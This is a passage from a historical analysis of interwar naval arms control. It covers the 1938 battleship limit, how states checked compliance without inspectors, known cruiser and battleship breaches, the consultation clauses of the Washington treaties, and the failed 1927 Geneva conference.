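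The British note asked for a reply by 20 February. Papers Past's *Text of Notes* explains that Britain set this date because it would soon publish its naval budget and, under the notification rules, had to tell the other treaty powers what it intended to build. Britain could not sensibly declare its programme without knowing whether to plan for Japanese ships above 35,000 tons.

On 12 February, Japan refused to give either the information or the assurances, and Hansard (1938) records that it also rejected talks on future limits. In its reply, quoted by ibiblio, Japan argued that without limits on numbers "the mere communication of information" would do nothing for fair disarmament. Press reports in Papers Past's *Navy Strength* gave the blunter explanation that a country with a weaker navy needed secrecy.

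This argument has some merit. Under a ceiling on numbers, information lets a weaker power see that a stronger one is keeping to its share, but without a ceiling it may only show the stronger power how much to build to stay ahead. The argument was also self-serving, because Japan was building battleships far above the treaty limit. Moreover, Britain was prepared to supply similar information in return for Japan's figures.

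That offer emerged from a private approach by the Japanese ambassador in London, who asked what assurances would make escalation unnecessary. The American embassy's account of a meeting on 1 March (Johnson, in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*) lists the tentative British terms:

- Japan would state that it had not built ships outside the treaty limits, was not building any and had no present intention of doing so.
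- It would give the maximum tonnage and gun calibre for each type of ship.
- It would warn the other powers before departing from these assurances.

The ambassador also asked whether Britain would publish the answers. The Foreign Office said that Parliament would have to know that the assurances were satisfactory, but that the figures could stay secret. This was a much lighter duty than supplying the fifteen particulars and waiting four months. British officials were not hopeful, and the effort failed. The New Zealand Herald's *Naval Race* (1938) reported at the end of May that Britain had spent six weeks seeking, without success, some sign from Tokyo that Japan would respect the 35,000-ton limit.

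### Escalation without proof

The three treaty powers now had a legal problem because nobody could show that Japan had met the condition for the escalator clause in Article 25, which applied when an outside power authorised, built or acquired a ship that exceeded the limits. The American Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, admitted in a telegram of 8 March that there was "no completely convincing evidence" (Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*). The French government had not been able to confirm the reports either.

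Hull thought the legal case would be stronger under Article 26, which covered other changes of circumstances. Japan's refusal to give information could count as such a change whether or not the rumours were true. But as worded, Article 26 released a party only from its yearly programme, not from the 35,000-ton limit. Article 25 did release a party from the limit, but only if the rumours were true, which the powers could not prove.

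Washington agreed to use Article 25 if the others preferred it. Because the reports were unproven, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)* Hull proposed telling the other governments that Japan's refusal to provide information left them no choice but to accept the reports.

The telegrams give some support to the institutionalist prediction that fear rises when information stops. Hull wrote that the refusal itself affected American security, and President Franklin Roosevelt's approval appears in the margin. But the telegrams also show that Hull wanted complete freedom over the size and guns of American battleships and at first opposed any new upper limit, so the refusal may have given Washington a justification for ships it already wanted. Japan's conduct fits the realist prediction better, since Japan kept its programme secret after it had decided to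 build.

The United States gave formal notice on 31 March 1938 that it would depart from the limits on capital ships. Britain did the same and sent similar notes to Germany and the Soviet Union. France chose to stay within the limits as long as no other power on the European continent exceeded them (Paul-Boncour, in *The French Minister for Foreign Affairs to the American Ambassador in France*).

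The treaty then required consultation to keep departures from its limits small. Britain wanted a lower ceiling than the United States did. The United States had dropped its objection to any limit by early May, when it said in a telegram that 45,000 tons was the lowest figure it could accept (U.S. State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*). The three-month waiting period, counted as ninety days from the American notice, ended on 29 June. The next day Britain, France and the United States signed a protocol that raised the limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons and left the maximum gun at 16 inches.

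Duff Cooper told Parliament that the new limit on battleship size was higher than Britain had wished. According to Hansard (1938), Britain had told the other naval powers with which it had treaties that for the present it would build nothing above 40,000 tons, and it hoped the other European navies would do the same. The UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938) records that Germany signed a matching protocol on the same day and that Italy joined the main one in December. Japan's secrecy had raised the limit even for European powers that did not regard Japan as their main rival. Under the higher limit, the treaty powers still had to send one another the particulars of each new ship before laying its keel.

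## Checking compliance without inspectors

None of the naval treaties gave a party the right to enter another's dockyard, so each government checked the others' reports against what it could find out for itself. Much of this information was public. The British and American navies needed money from their legislatures, so their programmes appeared in budgets and debates before work began. Commercial yearbooks such as *Jane's Fighting Ships* listed every navy's ships with their guns and tonnage. They were useful for counting ships but poor at exposing false tonnages, because the editors mostly had to print the figures governments announced.

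The US Navy's Office of Naval Intelligence (ONI) relied mainly on open sources. Munson, in *ONI and the Washington Naval Conference of 1921-1922*, reports that ONI found 95 per cent of the information it sought on Japan in Japanese-language publications. Its attachés, naval officers posted to embassies, read the press and visited dockyards when they could. They also questioned friends, foreign engineers and travellers, some of whom talked more freely after drinking. ONI's staff fell from more than 300 in 1918 to 42 in 1920, and allowances for attachés were so small that the navy often chose men with private money.

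ONI admitted before the Washington conference that it did not know how many ships Japan was building. It often could not establish their exact tonnage either, because Japan's navy ministry issued misleading figures and ONI could not tell how misleading they were. The treaty made counting ships much easier, because Japan agreed to a list of capital ships and a ban on new ones, so analysts only had to look for capital ships not on the list. ONI assumed that every signatory would try to evade the limits, and it made finding violations one of its tasks.

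### Codebreaking in 1921–22 and afterwards

The American government also read Japan's diplomatic cables. Herbert Yardley, a former State Department code clerk, ran a Cipher Bureau in New York under cover of a firm that compiled codes for businesses. The National Security Agency's *The Black Chamber* (2021) states that he broke the Japanese delegation's cipher during the conference, while the U.S. Army says he did so shortly before it. According to the Army, the bureau deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months.

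The most valuable messages disclosed the lowest ratio that Tokyo would accept, which let the American negotiators hold out for 60 per cent. They probably did not need the help. The historian John Ferris, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *United States Cryptologic History*, thinks the same ratio might have emerged anyway, because Britain and the United States both insisted on it and the *New York Times* had guessed how far Japan would go. The Japanese navy's reasons for accepting less than 70 per cent support his view. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference*, quotes a message in which senior officers told Katō that 70 per cent was essential, but that Japan could not match American building if the talks collapsed.

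Cables of this kind were mainly useful in bargaining, because they revealed what a government would settle for rather than whether it was complying with a treaty. At the London conference of 1930, Britain's codebreakers read the messages of every delegation, and Ferris credits them with reassuring ministers that Japan's civilian leaders wanted an agreement. Intercepts also caused needless alarm by suggesting that a French diplomat in Tokyo and the Japanese navy might work together to wreck the conference. The French government had not authorised the diplomat's approach, and Japan's foreign minister rejected it.

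Naval messages were more useful for judging ships. *Pearl Harbor Revisited* (Parker, 1994) recounts that American agents secretly photographed the Japanese navy's code book twice between 1921 and 1927. In 1936 a decrypted message gave the trial results for the modernised Japanese battleship Nagato. The ship could exceed 26 knots, while the US Navy was planning 24 knots for its own new battleships, so the US Navy raised its requirement to 28. Japan had broken no rule, because the treaties did not limit speed. In this case better information led the United States to build a more capable ship, the opposite of what one would expect from the institutionalist argument.

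### What an outsider could see

A capital ship took years to build, usually on an open slipway in view of thousands of workers and passers-by. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) collects three governments' views on this visibility. The British Admiralty told the Cabinet in 1932 that nobody needed inspectors to establish the number of ships or the size of their guns. American officials considered the capital ship "easy to count and difficult to hide", and the French said that a navy could hardly lay a keel without the world knowing.

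Scrapping was also easy to check. The 1922 treaty named the ships each power had to give up, and its replacement tables set years for later disposals. Italy's table, reproduced by ibiblio, lists the Dante Alighieri for 1931 and the Leonardo da Vinci for 1933. A navy could not secretly return a ship to service after breaking it up or sinking it. Munson gives the example of Japan's unfinished battleship Tosa, which the Japanese navy used for weapons tests and then scuttled in February 1925.

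Displacement was much harder to judge. A floating ship displaces its own weight of water, so an observer who knows the shape of the hull and how deep it sits can calculate its weight that day. But standard displacement excludes fuel, and an outsider seldom knows how much fuel is on board. For example, the volunteer-edited Military Wiki's *Italian cruiser Gorizia* gives the heavy cruiser a standard displacement of 11,683 tons, against a treaty limit of 10,000, and a full-load displacement of 14,301. The difference between the two displacements, about 2,600 tons, is larger than the ship's 1,683-ton excess over the limit, so with little fuel aboard it would have floated no deeper than a legal ship of the same shape with full tanks.

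Armour thickness was harder still to establish from outside, and the 1936 treaty did not require governments to report it. Attachés had even less chance of seeing work on remote Pacific islands, where the United States long suspected Japan of building.

### The known and alleged breaches

The table gives the main cases in standard tons. The actual figures vary somewhat between sources, because ships gained weight during construction and refits.

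| Ship | Declared | Actual | How others learned | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexington and Saratoga, US carriers completed in 1927 | 33,000 each | About 36,000 each | The US Navy's own ship lists mentioned an extra allowance | Disputed reading of the 1922 treaty |
| Gorizia, Italian cruiser completed in 1931 | 10,000 | About 11,700 | British dockyard staff examined it at Gibraltar in 1936 | Violation of the 1922 treaty |
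| Mogami class, Japanese cruisers begun in 1931 | 8,500 each | About 11,000 each | Foreign experts doubted the figure; Japanese records confirmed the excess after the war | Violation, made worse by design errors |
| Bismarck, German battleship begun in 1936 | 35,000 | About 41,000 | Britain established the true size only during the war | False declaration to Britain; Germany was outside the Washington and London treaties |
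| Yamato, Japanese battleship begun in 1937 | Nothing | About 64,000 | Rumours in 1938; full details only after the war | No treaty in force for Japan |

The United States converted two unfinished battlecruisers into the aircraft carriers Lexington and Saratoga. The treaty allowed 33,000 tons for each carrier, and the United States justified an extra 3,000 tons each under a clause that let navies add protection against air and submarine attack to existing ships. Jon Hoffman, a Marine Corps officer who taught history at the US Naval Academy, treats this as bending the rules. He adds that Britain protested about how far the United States had modernised its battleships. These arguments were about what the treaty permitted, and Britain did not need to uncover a secret to have them.

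Italy wanted its new heavy cruisers to carry more armour than a 10,000-ton ship could bear, so it knowingly exceeded the limit. Britain learned of this by luck in 1936, when an aviation fuel explosion off Morocco damaged one of the cruisers, the Gorizia. The ship went to Gibraltar for repairs, where British staff could examine its hull in dock. Routine port visits might never have confirmed the violation.

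Hoffman says that Japan understated the displacement of new cruisers by as much as 3,000 tons. In the Mogami class, part of the discrepancy was deliberate, since Japan declared 8,500 tons while its designers were planning for about 9,500. The rest was error, as the ships came out heavier than the designers intended. They carried too much armament on a light hull, and the navy later had to add still more weight to strengthen and stabilize them.

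Hoffman also argues that the false figures did not give Japan more ships than the treaties allowed. That was true in the 1920s, but the London treaty of 1930 capped the total tonnage of Japan's light cruisers, which then included the Mogamis. If each of the four ships weighed 2,500 tons more than declared, Japan would have hidden 10,000 tons, more than the declared tonnage of a fifth Mogami.

Germany told Britain that the *Bismarck* would displace 35,000 tons, but the ship was about a sixth larger. Germany was bound by its 1937 agreement with Britain and by a 1935 one that capped its fleet at 35 per cent of British tonnage. After the battleship limit rose to 45,000 tons in June 1938, Germany could have declared the true figure without exceeding the limit. The case casts doubt on the Admiralty's assurance to the Cabinet in 1932 that "large excess would be readily detected".

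The Yamato did not violate the naval treaties, though writers often cite it as Japan's greatest violation. Japan began the design in 1934, which the treaties did not restrict, and laid the keel in 1937, after its treaty obligations had ended. Hoffman is therefore right to reject claims such as Parker's that Japan built the Yamato and its sister ship, the Musashi, in breach of existing treaties. Hoffman's figure of 72,000 tons includes fuel, so it overstates the ship's size on the treaty measure, but the Yamato was far above the old limit by either measure.

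The secrecy was effective. In the spring of 1940 American codebreakers worked on a Japanese code for naval supplies, hoping to learn the two ships' characteristics, but Parker records that they failed. A government determined to keep foreigners away could therefore conceal the size of the largest battleship in the world, even if rumours of its existence spread. The treaties of the 1920s had not depended on measuring such a ship, because any new Japanese capital ship would have been a breach during the building holiday, whatever its size.

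### The transparency–security trade-off

If inspectors could have settled these questions, it is reasonable to ask why governments did not send them. Coe and Vaynman answer with a model of two states, one that might secretly arm and one that watches it. They start from the temptation to cheat. The watching state can reward restraint, for instance with a better political settlement, and can withdraw the reward if it catches the other side arming. An agreement without inspectors is possible if this potential loss is at least as large as the expected gain from cheating:

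δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance that the watching state notices an attempt to arm in a given period, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period. S is the value an agreement preserves by sparing the two sides an arms race or war. G is how much more the cheating state would get from arming successfully than from being punished, and k is the cost of the attempt. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts future payoffs.

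An invented example shows why the speed of arming matters. Let S be 2, G be 6, k be 0.2 and δ be 0.9. If an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in each period, the watching state needs only about a 10 per cent chance of noticing it to make cheating unattractive. If the chance of success is 30 per cent, the watching state needs about a 70 per cent chance of noticing. Battleships were so slow to build that a relatively low chance of noticing was enough to make cheating unattractive.

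When spies and newspapers cannot make detection likely enough, the arming state can let inspectors in. But inspectors may also see how strong its defences are, where its stores lie and what it lacks. Past some level of access, the watching state would gain more by exploiting this knowledge than by keeping the agreement, so the arming state will refuse to go that far. Suppose an agreement needs a 70 per cent chance of detecting cheating, but the arming state can safely allow only enough access for a 50 per cent chance. No agreement is then possible, although both sides would prefer one to an arms race. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. They also show that without this trade-off an agreement would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because a state with nothing to lose from inspection could allow as much access as its rival required.

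The interwar record on armies and aircraft fits this well. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly from trained reservists, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so outsiders could not easily tell peaceful activity from preparation for war. Inspection was feasible, since the Allies had supervised German disarmament after 1919 and both Britain and France thought the supervision had worked. But Britain would not accept inspection of its own forces. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors might discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and the next year its minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard".

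British ministers were worried about France as well as about enemies. Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help France against a German attack, and ministers feared that the French would stop believing the promise if they saw how little Britain had to back it. This goes beyond the formal model, in which the danger comes from the inspecting state. American officials had the simpler fear that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

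The best explanation of why the treaties needed no inspectors is that governments thought they could already see enough of each other's capital ships. But this does not explain why the powers limited capital ships and not others. Cruisers were also large, slow to build and hard to hide, and the Admiralty was confident that it would hear even of a new submarine. Governments could see enough of these ships to make a limit practicable, but they did not agree on the number until 1930.

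Coe and Vaynman also describe the naval treaties as agreements without cooperative monitoring. This is a little too simple by their own definition, because they count voluntary reports as cooperation and all three treaties required reports. The powers had chosen a mild form of openness, in which each government decided what to write in its reports and no other government inspected its shipyards.

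### Whether cheating mattered in the 1920s

Hoffman concludes that treaty violations played no significant part in the outcome of the Second World War. He attributes Japan's early victories in surface battles around Guadalcanal to better tactics, training and weapons, and notes that aircraft decided most other engagements. This is a fair answer to the charge that Japan gained an advantage by cheating, but the result of a war in the 1940s is indirect evidence of whether cheating upset the balance in the 1920s.

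Even if all eight of the large cruisers that Japan was building or planning in 1927 had exceeded their declared size by the full 3,000 tons that Hoffman mentions, the hidden total would have been 24,000 tons, less than one battleship. The treaty allowed the United States 210,000 more tons of capital ships than Japan. Lawful cruiser building also made more difference than the hidden tonnage could have. By Hoffman's count, Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction in 1927 and the United States had 155,000, a gap of 59,000 tons that the treaty allowed.

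A hidden battleship could have changed the naval balance. The tonnage ceilings allowed Japan nine capital ships of 35,000 tons each and the United States fifteen. A tenth Japanese ship would have raised the ratio from 60 to 67 per cent, close to the 70 per cent that Japan's naval staff had wanted. But an extra battleship would also have been the hardest kind of violation to conceal. The breaches that escaped notice in the 1920s were too small to matter much.

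## The duty to consult in the Pacific treaties

A government that suspected another of cheating, or felt less safe than before, could only ask the other powers to talk, since it had no court or inspector to turn to. The agreements of 1921–22 included several duties to consult, in the naval treaty and in the two political treaties from the same conference, the Four-Power Treaty on Pacific islands and the Nine-Power Treaty on China.

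These duties differ in how much they demand. A duty to communicate requires governments to exchange views, which they can do by telegram. A duty to meet requires them to send delegates to a conference, and a duty to act requires them to address the problem, for example by sending a fleet. Alliances usually contain a duty to act, but consultation clauses do not.

| Clause | When it applies | What the parties must do | Kind of duty |
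|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo-Japanese Alliance, until 1923 | War, in the cases the alliance covered | Give military or naval support | Act |
| Four-Power Treaty, Article I | A dispute between parties over a Pacific question affects their rights to islands, and diplomacy has not settled it | Invite the other parties to a joint conference | Meet |
| Four-Power Treaty, Article II | An outside power's aggression threatens those rights | Communicate "fully and frankly" about what to do | Communicate |
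| Nine-Power Treaty, Article VII | A party thinks a situation involves the treaty and makes discussion desirable | Communicate fully and frankly with the other powers concerned | Communicate |
| Washington Naval Treaty, Article XXI | A party thinks that changed circumstances have materially affected its naval security | Confer, at that party's request, on amending the treaty | Meet |
| Article XXI, second paragraph | Eight years after the treaty takes effect | Attend a conference, arranged by the United States, on technical and scientific change | Meet |
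| Article XXII | A party at war suspends its obligations | The others consult on temporary changes; all confer after the war | Communicate, then meet |
| Article XXIII | A party's notice of termination takes effect | Confer within one year | Meet |

Under the naval treaty, as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, a worried government could easily get a meeting, but any other party could block the change it wanted because amendments needed mutual agreement. If a party went to war and the remaining parties' consultation under Article XXII failed, each of them could suspend its own obligations until the war ended.

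The Four-Power Treaty treated disputes among its members differently from threats by outsiders. If Japan had threatened the American Philippines, Article I would have called for a conference that included Japan. If a country outside the treaty had made the threat, the four powers would only have had to communicate about measures to take "jointly or separately", in the words of the National Library of New Zealand's *The Pacific Treaty between the United States of America, the British Empire* (1921). Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, an American delegate, blurred this difference when he presented the treaty to the Washington Conference. The Directory and Chronicle's *Washington Conference Resolutions* (1927) records him describing the duty in the second case as "similar action", which would have meant a conference.

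The Nine-Power Treaty had the loosest consultation clause and the most ambitious promises. In Article I, reproduced in ibiblio's *Treaty between the United States of America, Belgium, the British Empire, China* (1922), the eight powers other than China agreed to respect China's independence and territory and to seek no special privileges there at the expense of other friendly states. Part of this had been a secret Japanese promise to Washington. Hughes recalled in 1932 that the negotiators had copied it into the treaty without disclosing its source. The conference also resolved to set up a Board of Reference in China to investigate disputes, but the Directory and Chronicle records that its remit covered only equal commercial opportunity and railways, which left out invasions.

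### The end of the Anglo-Japanese alliance

The Four-Power Treaty replaced a twenty-year alliance between Britain and Japan. According to an official New Zealand report of 1922, held by the National Library of New Zealand, the alliance had outlived its original purpose and other powers had come to suspect it. Britain was reluctant to break with Japan and hoped to merge the alliance into a wider scheme of cooperation. The United States and the British Dominions pressed London to end it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Four-Power Treaty*. The alliance formally ended when the four powers completed ratification, which UK Parliament dates to 17 August 1923.

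Britain and Japan had earlier tried to exclude war with the United States from their alliance. Article 4 released a partner from fighting any country with which that partner had a general arbitration treaty. Britain was negotiating one with Washington at the time, but the US Senate did not ratify it, according to Hansard (1921). Britain and the United States did ratify a treaty creating a peace commission in 1914. Even a valid exemption would only have freed Britain from fighting the United States for Japan's sake. Japan could still have joined a British war with the United States, as the US Navy's General Board expected it to do.

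Japan lost the promise of British military help and some assurance that Britain would not side with the Americans. The treaty ratios show how much this mattered, since Britain and Japan together would have had 1.6 times the American allowance of capital ships, while Britain and the United States together would have 3.3 times Japan's. Britain, whose main fleet was in European waters, lost its claim to help from the strongest navy in the western Pacific.

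In exchange, Japan received a promise that the other signatories would respect its islands and consult about them. But a supplementary agreement of February 1922, the U.S. State Department's *Treaty Series No. 670*, limited the treaty's coverage of Japanese territory to southern Sakhalin, Formosa, the Pescadores and the former German islands that Japan held under a League of Nations mandate. The duty to consult did not cover the home islands, which the alliance had helped to protect.

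### Why the US Senate added a reservation

Senators had refused to let the United States join the League of Nations, partly because they feared an obligation to defend other countries. Some saw the same danger in the Four-Power Treaty. If the powers agreed on "efficient measures" against an aggressor, they might expect the United States to help carry them out. Senator Frank Brandegee at first proposed three reservations, which Papers Past's *Ratification Reported* lists:

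- The United States would have no moral obligation to use force under Article II.
- Agreements reached at a joint conference would not bind it without the consent of Congress.
- A violation by one party would release the others.

The Senate adopted a shorter version, which stated that the treaty contained "no commitment to armed force, no alliance, no obligation to join in any defense". Senators accepted this version by 90 votes to 2, according to Papers Past's *Pacific Treaty Ratified*, and approved the treaty by 67 to 27.

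They also suspected a secret bargain. Westcott's *Notes on International Affairs from March 5 to April 5* reprints remarks by Paul Cravath, a New York lawyer, that Senator Borah brought before the Senate. Cravath said the American delegates had told him of an unwritten understanding with Britain to cooperate closely in any future emergency. He added that a combined Anglo-American fleet could dominate Japan and make it keep its promises. The delegates and President Harding denied that any such understanding existed, and Cravath denied having cited the delegates as his authority. If it had existed, the treaty's promise to consult Japan would have concealed a commitment against that country.

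A second Senate reservation kept questions of domestic jurisdiction out of the joint conferences, including immigration law, over which Washington and Tokyo persistently quarreled. Westcott also reprints a report that the French premier, Raymond Poincaré, planned a reservation like the American one on force, so that France would not carry obligations that another party had refused.

Lodge thought the treaty's main achievement was ending the Anglo-Japanese alliance. The Harvard Crimson's *Maltreating the Treaty*, an editorial written during the Senate debate, made the same point and reassured opponents that the United States had promised only to communicate: "after that we can do as we like." It still argued that all four powers could feel safer about their islands and would need fewer warships. This reasoning is close to the institutionalist argument, but it relies on the promise to respect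 one another's islands at least as much as on the promise to talk.

### Conferences under the naval treaty

The naval powers held no conference under the Four-Power Treaty. The lack of one during the crises of the 1930s is weak evidence about whether the duty to consult worked, because the treaty protected islands and Japan was expanding on the Asian mainland.

The naval treaty's duties to meet had more practical effect. The treaty came into force in August 1923, so the conference on technical change was due after August 1931. The powers had already met in London in 1930 and revised the limits.

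Japan's notice of termination in 1934 meant that, under Article XXIII, the parties had to meet by the end of 1935. The second London conference opened shortly before that deadline. The 1930 treaty had also called for a conference that year, so Article XXIII was not the only reason for it. The article did not require Japan's delegates to compromise or to stay, and they walked out. The meeting was still useful to Britain, France and the United States, which agreed on the 1936 treaty without Japan.

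### Manchuria and Shanghai, 1931–33

When the Japanese army began to seize Manchuria in September 1931, it challenged the central promise of the Nine-Power Treaty. The US Senate had approved the treaty without a dissenting vote. Senator Oscar Underwood, one of the American delegates, had defended it by arguing that, although no signatory had to use force, moral pressure from the other signatories would carry great weight with an offender.

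On 7 January 1932, the United States responded by telling both Japan and China in a note that it would not recognise any situation or agreement they brought about that violated the treaty and affected American rights. It also relied on the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which most countries had renounced war.

The fighting spread to Shanghai later that month. On 8 February the Japanese foreign ministry proposed barring Chinese troops from zones around China's main commercial cities. Its spokesman admitted that this would break the Nine-Power Treaty but said that ten years' trial had shown it to be ineffective. Japan had also refused to let other countries even observe its talks with China about Manchuria. The US Secretary of State, Henry Stimson, listed both statements in a draft declaration that he sent to Geneva (U.S. State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland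 (Wilson)*).

Stimson wanted Britain and other signatories to join him in declaring, under Article VII, that the treaty was still in force and that they would not recognise changes made in breach of it. The British Foreign Secretary, Sir John Simon, hesitated. Britain could also act through the League of Nations, and on 16 February twelve members of the League Council appealed to Japan to respect its treaty obligations. Two days later Stimson revised his draft to follow all of Simon's suggestions, as he noted in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Trans-Atlantic Telephone Conversation* (1932). He still thought it most important that at least Britain and the United States act together under the treaty.

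On 23 February Stimson gave up waiting and set out the American position alone. In *Letter from Henry L. Stimson to William Borah* (1932), he argued that the Washington agreements depended on one another. The United States had given up its lead in battleship building and left Guam and the Philippines without further fortification partly because the other powers had promised to respect China, so a government could not discard that promise without affecting the other agreements.

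This was the strongest use anyone made of the treaty during the crisis, because it linked a breach in China to the naval limits that Japan valued. But Stimson did not say that the United States would build ships or fortify islands in response. When a member of Parliament asked what the British government would do about the letter, Eden, then a junior foreign minister, replied that Britain had already made its attitude clear (Hansard (1932)).

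Consultation did help spread the policy of non-recognition. Stimson pressed for the League Assembly to adopt it, which it did in March 1932. This let governments refuse Japan legal title to Manchuria, but they could not make it leave, and Japan held the territory until 1945.

### The Brussels conference of 1937

In July 1937 Japan and China began a full-scale war. Belgium, at Britain's request and with American approval, invited the parties to the Nine-Power Treaty to confer in Brussels under Article VII. Every party except Japan accepted. The Soviet Union, which had not signed the treaty, also attended, while Germany declined.

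The invitation mentioned only peaceable methods of ending the war. *Report of the United States Delegate to the Conference at Brussels* (Davis, 1937) describes instructions that did not provide for a discussion of stronger pressure but did not rule one out once mediation had failed. President Roosevelt hoped to keep the conference going for some time, call on Japan repeatedly to take part, and turn public opinion against Japan. He also told Norman Davis, the American delegate, that the powers needed a practical way to check Japan's conquests to avoid an eventual war with Japan.

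On 7 November the conference offered Japan talks with a small group of governments. Japan refused on 12 November, arguing that its conflict with China lay outside the treaty. This exposed a weakness in Article VII, under which any party could decide that a situation called for discussion, but nobody could compel a party that disagreed to answer. In the *Declaration Adopted by the Conference at Brussels On November 15, 1937* (1937), reproduced by ibiblio, most of the delegates rejected Japan's reading and said they now had to consider a common attitude towards it. Italy voted against the declaration, and Norway, Sweden and Denmark abstained.

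China's delegate, Wellington Koo, had already asked the powers to withhold supplies from Japan and send help to China. In a speech reported in Papers Past's *Conciliation and Soft Words Of No Avail*, he told them that soft words were useless because Japan took the conference's efforts as a sign of weakness. The delegates adopted neither measure. On 24 November they reaffirmed the principles of the treaty, urged an end to the fighting and suspended their sittings. Davis called this a recess, but the conference never met again.

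Davis listed six achievements in his report. The first was that nineteen governments had learned one another's positions, and the second was that Japan had shown it was unwilling to accept conciliation. The others were clarifications, reaffirmations and notices that the powers would stay concerned. None of the six had changed what the Japanese army was doing. *The Nine-Power Treaty* (1937), an editorial published in New Zealand's Wanganui Chronicle in the first week of the conference, had already called the gathering "an innocuous affair" whose first purpose was to fulfil the treaty at least in outward show.

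### Whether the duty to talk steadied expectations

Institutionalists can point to some effects of consultation. Stimson changed his text to suit Britain, and the League came to share the American policy of non-recognition. In 1938 consultation helped Britain, France and the United States agree on a new size limit for battleships. In these cases governments that already wanted much the same thing used talks to settle the details, and none of them had to persuade a power that rejected the common aim.

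The record on Japan supports the realists. Japan attended talks only when it had something to gain from negotiation. Britain chose the forum that suited it. The duty to communicate did not determine what any government was prepared to risk in China.

Failed consultation may even have done harm. In February 1932 the British representative at the League Council warned that if the fighting continued, the Nine-Power Treaty and the other peace agreements would "inevitably lose the confidence of the world" (Hansard (1932)). Japanese officials were already calling the treaty ineffective. Each conference that ended in a statement gave them more reason to expect only another statement, which made expectations steadier but restraint less likely.

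The clearest gain in reassurance came at the beginning, when the Four-Power Treaty ended the Anglo-Japanese Alliance and its commitment to fight. This removed the General Board's argument for a fleet equal to the British and Japanese navies combined. The new duty to consult may have added little beyond making the end of the alliance easier for London and Tokyo to accept.

The objection that the clauses bound nobody is mostly accurate, but a stronger promise was not available. The Four-Power Treaty needed the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting, and it passed with only four votes to spare even with an explicit statement that it did not commit the United States to use force.

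## The failed Geneva conference of 1927 and the recovery at London in 1930

The naval powers also held talks that no treaty required. The United States, Britain and Japan failed to limit their smaller warships at Geneva in the summer of 1927 but succeeded at London in 1930. Comparing the two conferences is a fair test of the claim that meeting reduces distrust, because the powers, the ships and most of the arguments were the same.

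The Geneva conference left the governments more suspicious of one another. If consultation reassures governments, even a failed conference should have made them slightly less so. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation*, places the low point of Anglo-American relations after the conference and the Anglo-French bargain that followed it.

### Why France and Italy stayed away

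In February 1927, President Calvin Coolidge invited the other four Washington powers to a naval conference at Geneva. He was disappointed with a League of Nations commission preparing for a general disarmament conference, and worried about British plans for sixteen heavy cruisers. Heavy cruisers carried 8-inch guns and mostly displaced about 10,000 tons, while light cruisers carried 6-inch guns.

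France declined to attend because Coolidge proposed to discuss only navies. Fanning (1994), in *Peace and Disarmament*, explains that the French wanted one agreement covering armies, fleets and aircraft, with a guarantee of their security. They also wanted each navy to have a single total tonnage that its government could divide among types of ship as it liked, so that France could have put much of its tonnage into submarines. Italy refused too, citing its poor relations with France, although the American ambassador thought that Mussolini wished to attend and that his generals and party leaders had overruled him.

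The absence of France and Italy limited what the other three powers could agree at Geneva. Time pointed out in June 1927 that because both countries relied on submarines, the three could hardly make serious cuts in submarines or in the ships that hunted them. Admiral Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, had told the British Cabinet that Britain might need fewer cruisers if France and Italy reduced their submarines and destroyers.

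### Cruisers for trade routes and cruisers for the Pacific

The three delegations soon made progress on destroyers and submarines, but not on cruisers. Their main positions were these:

| Question | Britain | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total tonnage | About 600,000 tons of cruisers | 250,000 to 300,000 tons at first, later a maximum of 400,000 | For cruisers and destroyers together, 450,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 300,000 for itself |
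| Number of cruisers | 70, of which 15 heavy | 25 heavy, with other cruisers up to the tonnage limit | No fixed number |
| Guns | 6-inch on all but the heavy cruisers | The right to put 8-inch guns on any cruiser | 8-inch guns even on a smaller class of about 8,000 tons |
| Ratio | 5:5:3 for heavy cruisers only | 5:5:3 for all cruisers | More than 60 per cent of the American total |

Admiral Jellicoe, who had commanded the British fleet at Jutland, explained to the conference why Britain wanted seventy cruisers. A fleet needed five cruisers for every three capital ships, so Britain's fifteen capital ships required twenty-five. That left forty-five to protect trade, of which about twelve would be refitting or refuelling at any time. The remaining thirty-three had to cover 80,000 miles of sea routes, or roughly one ship for every 2,500 miles. Britain could afford seventy cruisers only if most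 of them were small.

The Americans had few naval bases, especially in the western Pacific, so they preferred large ships that could travel far without refuelling. They also remembered how the British blockade of Germany had interfered with American shipping before 1917, and wanted a navy "second to none" so that it could not happen again. According to Time's *International Cruiser Crux*, they also opposed the small cruiser because Britain had more than forty fast steamers that could serve as cruisers in wartime, and these would be much more useful if the regular cruisers they met had only 6-inch guns.

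No single rule suited both navies:

- **A low limit on total tonnage.** At 400,000 tons, seventy British cruisers would have averaged only about 5,700 tons each.
- **A high limit on total tonnage.** At 600,000 tons, the United States would have had to build far more than it wanted in order to equal Britain, and Congress would probably not have paid for it.
- **Equal tonnage with a free choice of guns.** The Americans could have built forty 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns, which would have outgunned most British ones.
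- **Small ships with 6-inch guns.** The British suggested a limit of 7,500 tons for new light cruisers. This would have reduced the range and firepower of American ships and made the British merchant fleet more valuable in war.

The British and American governments both said they accepted parity, but they meant different things by it. The Americans meant equal ceilings. Austen Chamberlain, the British Foreign Secretary, told Parliament that Britain did not dispute whatever parity the United States needed, but his officials thought the United States needed much less than Britain did.

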